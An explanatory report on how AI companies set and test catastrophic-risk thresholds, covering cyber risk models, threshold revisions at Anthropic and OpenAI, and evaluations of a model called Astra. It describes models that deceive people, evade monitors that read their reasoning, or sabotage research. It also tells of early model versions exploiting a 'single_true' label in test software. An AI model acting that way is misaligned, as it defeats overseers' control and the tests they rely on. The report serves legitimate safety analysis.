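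Unlike the other threats, automated research could cause harm even if everyone involved meant well and every system followed its instructions. Anthropic's threshold covers several fields, but the company is currently testing only for the automation of AI research, partly because it finds this easier to assess. AI research also matters more than the other fields in one respect, because faster progress there could make all the other threats arrive sooner.

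Meta has turned this abstract concern into a scenario that a company could watch for, in which AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. The slowness of human research is normally a disadvantage to a developer, but it also gives safety staff time to do their work.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A threat model can be purely descriptive, or analysts can attach numbers to it. To calculate risk, Murray and colleagues multiply how often someone starts the chain of events by how likely the chain is to run to the end and by how much harm follows.

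Suppose, for illustration, that people attempt a certain kind of attack ten times a year. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 1/1,000 × 10,000, or 100 a year. Now suppose a new AI model triples the chance of success. The expected number rises to 300, so the model adds 200. If the company's safeguards remove 90 per cent of the added risk, the model adds only 20 expected deaths a year.

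The next table shows what happens if some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | Expected deaths a year without the model | Added by the model | Left after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Success chance is really 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Success chance is really 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| The model raises success thirtyfold | 100 | 2,900 | 290 |
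| The model also doubles the number of attempts | 100 | 500 | 50 |

A tenfold error in the starting chance of success changes every figure tenfold. If the analyst doesn't know whether that chance is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the remaining risk could be anywhere from 2 to 200 deaths a year. Uncertainty about the number of attempts or the death toll would widen the range further. The last row shows that a model can attract new attackers as well as help existing ones.

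It would also take a long time to discover the error from experience. An average of 100 deaths a year here means about a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and no deaths in most years. If attempts are independent, the chance of going 20 years without a successful attack is about 82 per cent, or about 55 per cent with the model's help and no safeguards. Twenty years without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model had tripled the danger.

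### What nuclear power and aviation do

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because they can't wait for meltdowns to learn how likely one is. They break a possible accident into smaller events, estimate how likely each one is and combine the estimates. Campos and colleagues explain that engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with the failure, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts with an initial problem, such as a burst pipe, and follows its possible consequences.

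Meta's approach of working back from a catastrophe resembles a fault tree, while asking where a new ability might lead is closer to an event tree. Safety engineers use both kinds of diagram because each can reveal routes to harm that the other misses. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to combine the two directions of threat modelling.

Where data is scarce, engineers ask experts for estimates and try to limit the usual biases. In the Delphi method, a common approach, experts make estimates separately, see or discuss each other's reasoning, and then revise their estimates. Monte Carlo simulation then combines the answers. A computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, which produces a range of outcomes instead of a single figure.

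These industries can compare the result with a fixed standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI developers have no equivalent standard, and estimating a risk does not settle how much of it they should accept.

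In February 2025, Campos and colleagues criticised the companies' frameworks for largely ignoring this body of knowledge. They found no well-defined limits on acceptable risk, little quantitative assessment and no systematic way of identifying risks. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so some of these findings may be out of date. The main documents still rely far more on descriptions of AI systems' abilities than on estimates of how likely harm is.

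The Frontier Model Forum gives reasons for the difference besides the lack of past data. A reactor has one purpose, while people use a general AI model for thousands. AI developers also worry more about deliberate misuse, whereas aviation safety is mainly about accidents. This last difference is especially important because criminals look for ways around safeguards.

These are good reasons to expect wide margins of error, but companies should still use the parts of the method that need no data. For example, they can draw a fault tree without assigning probabilities to the events in it.

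### Nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI, the research group behind much of this criticism, has also tried to do the work itself. It began with a small study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which eleven experts estimated how much AI models would help a criminal group develop and use malware, depending on the difficulty of the hacking challenges the models could solve. The experts thought the models of the time might raise the group's likelihood of success by 5 to 10 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges could help significantly.

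A much larger attempt followed in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps, as in the five-step example above.

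The team first estimated each risk in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They then linked AI's contribution to two existing tests: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They estimated, for several levels of difficulty, how much better attackers such as a ransomware gang would do with help from a model that could solve a puzzle that hard. When a new model scores higher, they can update their risk estimates without starting again.

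Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Even one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, and a second round after a group discussion. For the other scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

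The results suggest that the AI available in October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought that AI already helped attackers research their victims and write personalized messages. In some scenarios AI mainly made attacks more likely to succeed, while in others it brought in more attackers or made each attack more damaging.

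In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder or mislead very skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. This lowered the average by removing some of the rare, very expensive outcomes, so part of the apparent fall in risk is probably a side effect of the method.

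The human estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by only 6 per cent on average. They differed far more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

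The underlying data is also poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet. Attackers also change their methods. The Cl0p ransomware group, for example, used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. Neither of the two tests measures how well a model can deceive people, although deception is central to phishing, the scenario with the largest increase.

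The October 2025 figures are already old by the standards of the field, because OpenAI has since judged that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues also included a more advanced case, an AI system that could reliably complete every task in both tests. This raised the estimated risk significantly further, though the human experts were much less certain about it. The team presents all its results as illustrations and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

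### Useful estimates or false precision

The people who produced these numbers don't want anyone to rely on them, but they say the numbers are useful, mainly because they make disagreements visible. Two experts may both say that a model would "significantly" help attackers while one imagines a 20 per cent increase and the other a tenfold one. Similarly, a reader could take "somewhat likely" in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report to mean 30 per cent or 60 per cent.

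Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly losses hardly change, someone can work out why. They also argue that a company can't know how much its safeguards reduce a risk that it has never estimated. A capability threshold can trigger stronger protections, but it doesn't show whether those protections are strong enough.

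The case against numerical estimates is that they can look far more certain than they are. A board member who reads "20 expected deaths a year" may not remember that the full range was 2 to 200, and a company that wants to release a model can choose the assumptions that give the lower figure. Forecasts can be checked against experience for common crimes such as phishing, but hardly at all for the rare disasters that the frameworks are mainly about. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks can at least set an upper limit on that risk, although the earlier calculation shows that the limit may be well above the actual risk.

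The estimates seem most useful for comparing options within the same threat model. In the invented example, safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the added risk do so whether the starting chance of success is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so a company can use the model to decide which safeguard to build first. For now, the estimates are much less reliable for deciding whether the remaining risk is below an absolute limit, because that depends on the starting chance, which nobody knows.

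A cruder scale may suit the evidence better. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that places both the likelihood and the severity of a harm in broad bands, each covering one or more powers of ten. Much of the disagreement between the human and simulated experts would not have changed an estimate this broad, which is still more informative than "somewhat likely".

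Quantitative methods are least ready for threats without a human attacker. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as weapons and manipulation, but they have tested it extensively only on cybercrime. Researchers modelling ransomware can start from a rough count of gangs and attacks, but they have no comparable record for estimating how often an AI system would attempt sabotage.

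## Setting the capability levels that call for action

A threat model describes a whole route to harm, from an attacker's first plan to the casualties. A company can't carry out that whole route as a test, so it has to reduce the threat model to an ability it can look for. Google DeepMind studies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. The resulting description is usually a sentence or two long, and small differences in its wording can have large consequences because so much depends on whether a model fits it.

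### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies a degree of help ("meaningful"), a person (a novice with some technical background), a result (a known biological or chemical threat) and a baseline (unlimited use of the tools of 2021). The person and the result come from the threat model. If the main worry is that a model could help an amateur who would otherwise fail in the laboratory, the threshold has to cover help that lets amateurs make a weapon, not just read about one.

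Other companies define these parts differently for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also concerns people with basic technical training, but it is met only if they could deploy the weapon as well as make or obtain it. A model that gave excellent laboratory advice but was useless for spreading a pathogen could fit OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's. Anthropic also limits its threshold to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and gives no explicit baseline.

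Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources rather than their training, and looks for additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on what the model can do, how many people would attempt an attack, and how often they would succeed. Estimating it comes closer to answering the company's ultimate question, but nobody can yet do so with confidence for rare disasters. Whether a novice can create a known pathogen is easier to study, but it is a poorer guide to how many people might die.

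None of the three companies puts a number on "meaningful" or "significant" help with known weapons. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a difficult laboratory task without the model and 15 per cent complete it with the model. One reviewer could call that a 50 per cent improvement, and another could point out that 85 per cent still fail. Vague wording lets experts weigh evidence that no formula would capture. It also leaves the decision to whoever interprets the wording, normally the company that wants to release the model.

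### Comparing the levels

The table gives the main thresholds in shortened form. OpenAI's column comes from its Preparedness Framework, not its legal document.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | Tracked: creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. Critical: adds expected harm on a severe scale | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic training. New weapons: takes the place of rare specialists |
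| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| AI research | High: has the effect of giving every researcher a very good engineering assistant. Critical: fully automates research | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Can replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |
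| Escape from human direction | None | Tracked: has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Manipulation | None | Critical: substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | None |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define "critical" differently. OpenAI's levels depend on the kind of danger. A capability is High if it could significantly increase existing dangers and Critical if it could create new ones. Google DeepMind sorts capabilities by the amount of harm, with severe harm at its Critical Capability Levels and significant but lesser harm at its Tracked Capability Levels. Google DeepMind's critical level for weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's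 Critical.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, because a model might otherwise pass a critical level between two rounds of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, and the company judges the risk acceptable, it may move the alert threshold without changing the critical level.

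Anthropic does not rank its four thresholds. The one for sabotage applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, so it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic could therefore cross it without training a new model, by relying more on an existing one and giving it more access.

The most obvious gap in Anthropic's column is cyberattacks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. The omission fits Anthropic's very high bar for catastrophe, but it leaves the company's policy without a threshold for the danger on which OpenAI first reached Critical.

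OpenAI uses three tiers in its legal framework. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat its High and Critical levels almost word for word, and the wording for cyber is nearly as close. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public sources or give limited help. The main addition is a set of tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

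The legal framework may already need a fourth cyber tier. Its Tier 3 is described in the same way as the Critical threshold, which OpenAI says its Astra model has met. The European code requires at least one tier beyond what a model has reached, and the framework's May 2026 edition has no tier above Tier 3.

### Why the baseline matters

Suppose a company sets its threshold at three times the baseline and moves the baseline forward each year. Suppose also that 100 in every 100,000 attempts by novices to make a pathogen succeed with the tools of 2021, and that each yearly generation of models raises the success rate by half.

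| Tools available | Successes per 100,000 attempts | Compared with 2021 | Compared with the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 100 | – | – |
| First generation of models | 150 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second generation | 225 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Third generation | 338 | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Fourth generation | 506 | 5.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Fifth generation | 759 | 7.6 times | 1.5 times |

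The third generation crosses the threshold if the baseline is fixed at 2021, but no generation crosses it if the baseline moves. After ten generations, an attempt would be nearly 58 times as likely to succeed as in 2021, yet a company using the moving baseline could still truthfully report that its latest model fell well short of tripling the danger.

A moving baseline is useful for showing what one release changes. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, holding back a new one may protect few people. Google DeepMind considers this separately from how serious the total danger has become. It defines its misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI, and considers other companies' models only later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

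Fixed baselines have their own problems. The conditions of 2021 are hard to recreate in a trial whose participants have used chatbots for years. Also, once every good model gives novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, the threshold no longer separates a fairly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The remedy is to add a higher level, because moving the baseline would hide how much the help from models has already increased.

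The choice of baseline year also matters. Anthropic mentions the best models of 2023 only as an example, and only in its threshold for new weapons. Any help those models gave would not count toward the threshold. This makes little difference for new weapons, because the models of 2023 were far from able to replace a world-leading specialist. It would matter more in a threshold for novices, who could already get some useful explanations from a chatbot in 2023. Google DeepMind gives no year. If its baseline is today's world without generative AI, it includes improvements in laboratory equipment since 2021, which OpenAI's baseline excludes.

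### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Models can reach Anthropic's research threshold in either of two ways. One is that they could fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as no more than five times what those employees cost.

The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the baseline rate. It compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

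Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when two years of progress happen in one. In its example, computing power triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient. These gains multiply, so the effective scale of its models rises 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years at that rate would give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold rise in one year. Doubling the yearly gain from 9 times to 18 times would amount to only about 1.3 years of progress.

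The same example shows why doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to double the pace of progress. Suppose AI helps researchers improve algorithms twice as fast, so that efficiency grows ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computing power still triples. The combined gain is 27-fold, or a year and a half of progress in one year. Two years of progress would be an 81-fold gain. To reach that in one year without buying computing power any faster, the company would need a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three years of work on algorithms. Researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive to do this, because extra research effort often brings diminishing returns.

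These invented cases show where the line falls.

| Case | Threshold reached? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers become twice as productive, but progress is only 1.5 times as fast | No | Progress itself must double |
| Progress doubles because the company buys far more computing power | No | Automation is not a substantial cause |
| Progress keeps its old pace, but would have halved without AI | No | Progress has not accelerated |
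| AI doubles the pace once, and further acceleration seems unlikely | No | The trend must point to more acceleration |
| The company expects AI to double the pace with its next models, and to raise it further after that | Yes | An expectation is enough |

The last case matters because evidence of faster progress arrives late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind the tested models is already over. A company that waited for the scores would make its safety decision after the work was finished. The disadvantage of relying on a forecast is that outsiders can check it only if the company publishes its basis. Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold applies after the fact, to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development and has substantially sped up progress. Google DeepMind can also use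 its own rate of progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does.

OpenAI combines both kinds of evidence but sets a much higher bar. Its leading indicator for Critical is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. Its lagging indicator is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the growth rate in Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one year would be an increase of about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for Anthropic's doubled pace. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently, but the same acceleration could easily put Anthropic past its research threshold and leave OpenAI well short of Critical.

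Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

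### How Anthropic's thresholds have changed

Anthropic publishes a reason for each revision of its policy, though some are much more informative than others. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models capable of autonomous replication, which means keeping themselves running, copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed the abilities it had described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

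The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic thought that such models might make progress unpredictable and too fast for the company to evaluate and deal with new risks. They might also be an early warning sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two to clarify which abilities would call for safeguards beyond ASL-3. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

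At the same time, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the old promise had also limited the company's freedom to decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the model.

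The February 2026 rewrite appears to have removed the entry-level research threshold, since the current edition lacks it and the changelog records no later removal. Anthropic described the remaining threshold in terms of fitting two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this was unclear, and in April Anthropic reworded it to specify that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The company described the change as mostly a clarification, but acknowledged in the policy's changelog that it also changed some of the substance to match what it had intended.

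In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It said only that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". The company explains in a footnote to the current wording that it has in mind the kind of team that real attackers could plausibly assemble.

Anthropic changed the research threshold again in July, deciding that it should not count as met if AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. The company argued that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. Anthropic admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is sound for a threshold about acceleration. But a company in that position would still depend on AI for much of its research, which would create opportunities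 for sabotage, and it would have to rely on its other thresholds to cover that risk.

### Corrected or moved?

Two explanations fit this record. Companies may have written their first thresholds before they understood the dangers, then corrected them as they learned more. Or they may have loosened the thresholds as their models approached them, because crossing one can require costly safeguards or a delay.

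The timing of these changes gives some grounds for suspicion. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published the policy that omits that threshold. The July rewording took effect a week before July 15, the date covered by Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by then, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of the risk report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate. OpenAI also decided to rewrite its framework as its models neared or reached its critical thresholds.

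However, honest corrections would often come at the same moment. Hardly anyone needs to know whether steady progress counts as acceleration until a model might be near the threshold, and trying to apply a rule is a good way to discover that it is ambiguous. The timing of a change therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is an honest correction.

Anthropic reworded its research threshold twice in 2026, each time ruling out a reading that would have made the threshold easier to cross. The first rewording excluded doubled productivity, and the second excluded steady progress with a large contribution from AI. Anthropic says it never meant to include these cases, which may be true, and two revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Other revisions made the policies stricter. Anthropic's earlier addition of the research threshold did so, as did Google DeepMind's tracked levels, which are meant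 to catch danger sooner.

The companies' behaviour near the thresholds also counts in their favour. When AI R&D-4 became hard to rule out, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below it but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In November 2026, according to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It could have waited, because it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. OpenAI likewise rated Astra as Critical under its existing wording, and was still using the rating in November when it released a specialised hacking model to vetted customers (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

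The most direct way to tell a correction from a moved threshold would be to apply the old and new wordings to the same test results and publish both conclusions. If the conclusions match, the revision made no difference to the models tested; otherwise, the company would have to explain why a model that used to count as dangerous no longer does. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most revisions, so outsiders can compare the wordings, but they can't apply them without the data. Much of the data for the research threshold is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An outside reviewer with private access would probably have to make the comparison.

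Readers would also benefit from knowing whether the people who drafted a revision had already seen the test results it would affect. Dated drafts could show this, and a company could go further by settling the wording before each round of tests. The reason for a revision should also be specific enough to check. Anthropic's July explanation is specific enough because it describes the exact case the company wanted to exclude, so readers can decide whether they agree. Its May explanation is harder to check because it leaves out what was wrong with the old wording and what the company had learned.

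The next revisions may provide better evidence. Anthropic is considering updating its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most capable models (UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*), and OpenAI has not yet published its rewritten framework. If OpenAI keeps Astra at Critical and adds a higher level for more dangerous models, the change will look like a correction. If OpenAI moves Astra to a lower level based on the same test results, it will need to show that its old description of the danger was wrong.

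## Testing whether a model is close to a threshold

No company can directly test for the abilities that its weapons thresholds describe. OpenAI, for example, can't have a novice try to make a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, so it tests the model for skills the novice would need from it and infers from the results whether the novice could succeed.

Testing usually starts with the cheapest methods and moves to more expensive ones. Automated question sets come first because a company can repeat them on each new version of a model. Specialists then probe the model by hand, which the industry calls red-teaming. Outside organisations also run their own tests, and occasionally someone funds a trial with human participants. The company's safety staff and leaders weigh all the results before deciding whether the model has reached the threshold.

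### What a question set can settle

A question set is a proxy, which means it measures something related to the danger but easier to score. It is better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at proving that the model has reached it. If a model can't work out why a routine experiment failed, it is unlikely to get an amateur through a harder one. But even a model that can may still be of little use to the amateur, who has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the correct steps by hand.

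OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing published with Astra's release in September, gives a detailed example from biology. OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially the know-how that scientists pick up by doing the work. It tests for this with four question sets. For each set, OpenAI used the scores of human experts to choose an "indicative threshold", a score that it takes as a sign that the model may have reached the High level.

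| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108, on errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

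The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses to answer scores no better than one that lacks the knowledge. Astra got 38 of the 60 tacit knowledge questions right, which is below the threshold. Counting its 16 refusals and guarded answers as correct raised the total to 54, which is above it. SecureBio, a biological risk nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Astra would then have scored 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is still above the threshold.

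Astra therefore passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning models now do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative. OpenAI is considering retiring both tests.

OpenAI uses different tests for its Critical level, which concerns experts developing new threats. In these tests, the model predicts the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. OpenAI also ran the tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse requests. Astra scored below all four thresholds, in one case 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose the thresholds with the help of a survey of outside experts and says most were difficult to set. The low scores are evidence that Astra is below Critical only if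 the tests measure abilities an expert attacker would need.

OpenAI retired two older tests at the same time. Both had flaws that were hard to spot in advance. In one, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true". The other test scored the model's DNA designs against another computer program's predictions, so a model could have done well by learning that program's mistakes.

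### Why a score is a lower bound

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model may have an ability that the testers failed to bring out. Trying to bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation. Testers can word the task differently, train the model further on similar problems, give it more time, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task.

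The time allowed for a test can alone change the result. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser, with up to 64 copies of itself working on parts of the problem. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

A model's chance of completing a task also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and an 88 per cent chance in 20. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved nine of ten long hacking exercises at least once, though its average success rate was only 59 per cent. The first result is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed.

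A score that counts refusals as correct can still underestimate what a model might do with better tools or more time. OpenAI calls this adjusted score a conservative upper bound on performance, but the bound applies only to that test, run in that way.

### A margin for growth

Even a perfect test measures only the model tested. The next version may be much more capable, and the company needs time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety margin to provide that time. The margin was measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first.

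The margin had to be larger than the rise between tests, or a model could pass one test and develop a dangerous ability before the next. Anthropic's later example used ninefold growth a year. At that rate, a given rise takes 12 × ln(rise) ÷ ln(9) months. The table also shows results for progress at twice that speed, which is 81-fold growth a year.

| Growth in effective compute | Time for a fourfold rise | Time for a sixfold rise | Rise in six months |
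|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a year | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3 times |
| 81 times a year | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9 times |

If the company relied on the fourfold rule alone, it would have about two months between the second test and the point of danger at the slower rate, or about five weeks at the faster rate. In that time it would have to finish the tests, agree on what the results meant and get its safeguards working.

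In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the margin because it could not confidently predict so far ahead. Instead, it asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next round of tests. It kept the fourfold rise as a reason for new tests, along with the time limit, which it extended to six months.

Six months is a reasonable interval at the slower rate of growth, since effective compute would only triple in that time. At the faster rate, effective compute would rise ninefold, which is more than the old margin. A company whose compute grew that fast would have to rely on the fourfold rule to prompt an earlier test.

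OpenAI's recent results suggest that a margin based only on compute would have been unreliable anyway. On one internal hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol could break into 1 of 22 targets, and its successor, Astra, could break into 10. On a test of predicting whether altered viral shells would package properly, Sol scored 0.529 and Astra scored 0.528. The two changes aren't directly comparable because tests differ in sensitivity, but a single step from one model to the next can cover most of the distance to one threshold and hardly any of the distance to another. Google DeepMind avoids this difficulty by defining its alert thresholds separately for each critical level.

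### When a company can't rule a threshold out

Cheap tests are best at showing that a model is below a threshold, so companies have to decide what to do when the tests no longer show this. When Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold, both acted as though it had. The alternative is to wait for proof that the model is dangerous, which may take months to get and, for weapons, may never come.

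In May 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 was close to its threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers the tests, which included knowledge questions, virology tasks, red-teaming by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon. After the tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help its threshold described, so it released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards the following month, as its models approached the High level for biology.

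Under this rule, a company may impose safeguards for an ability that the model turns out not to have, and those safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientists and security researchers. A company that designs its own tests can also decide how hard to look for evidence that would trigger the rule, and it has an incentive not to look hard. Without the rule, though, a company would benefit even more from a lack of evidence, since it could keep releasing models simply because it had not finished testing them.

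### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first applied the rule to its highest level, Critical, in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence was expert opinion and internal tests from the previous few days, which showed large advances in hacking and long programming tasks. OpenAI published no scores at this stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

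OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for the classification. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and began monitoring all uses in which Astra could take actions. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On August 18, OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary.

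On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. It cited several kinds of evidence, and they are not equally strong.

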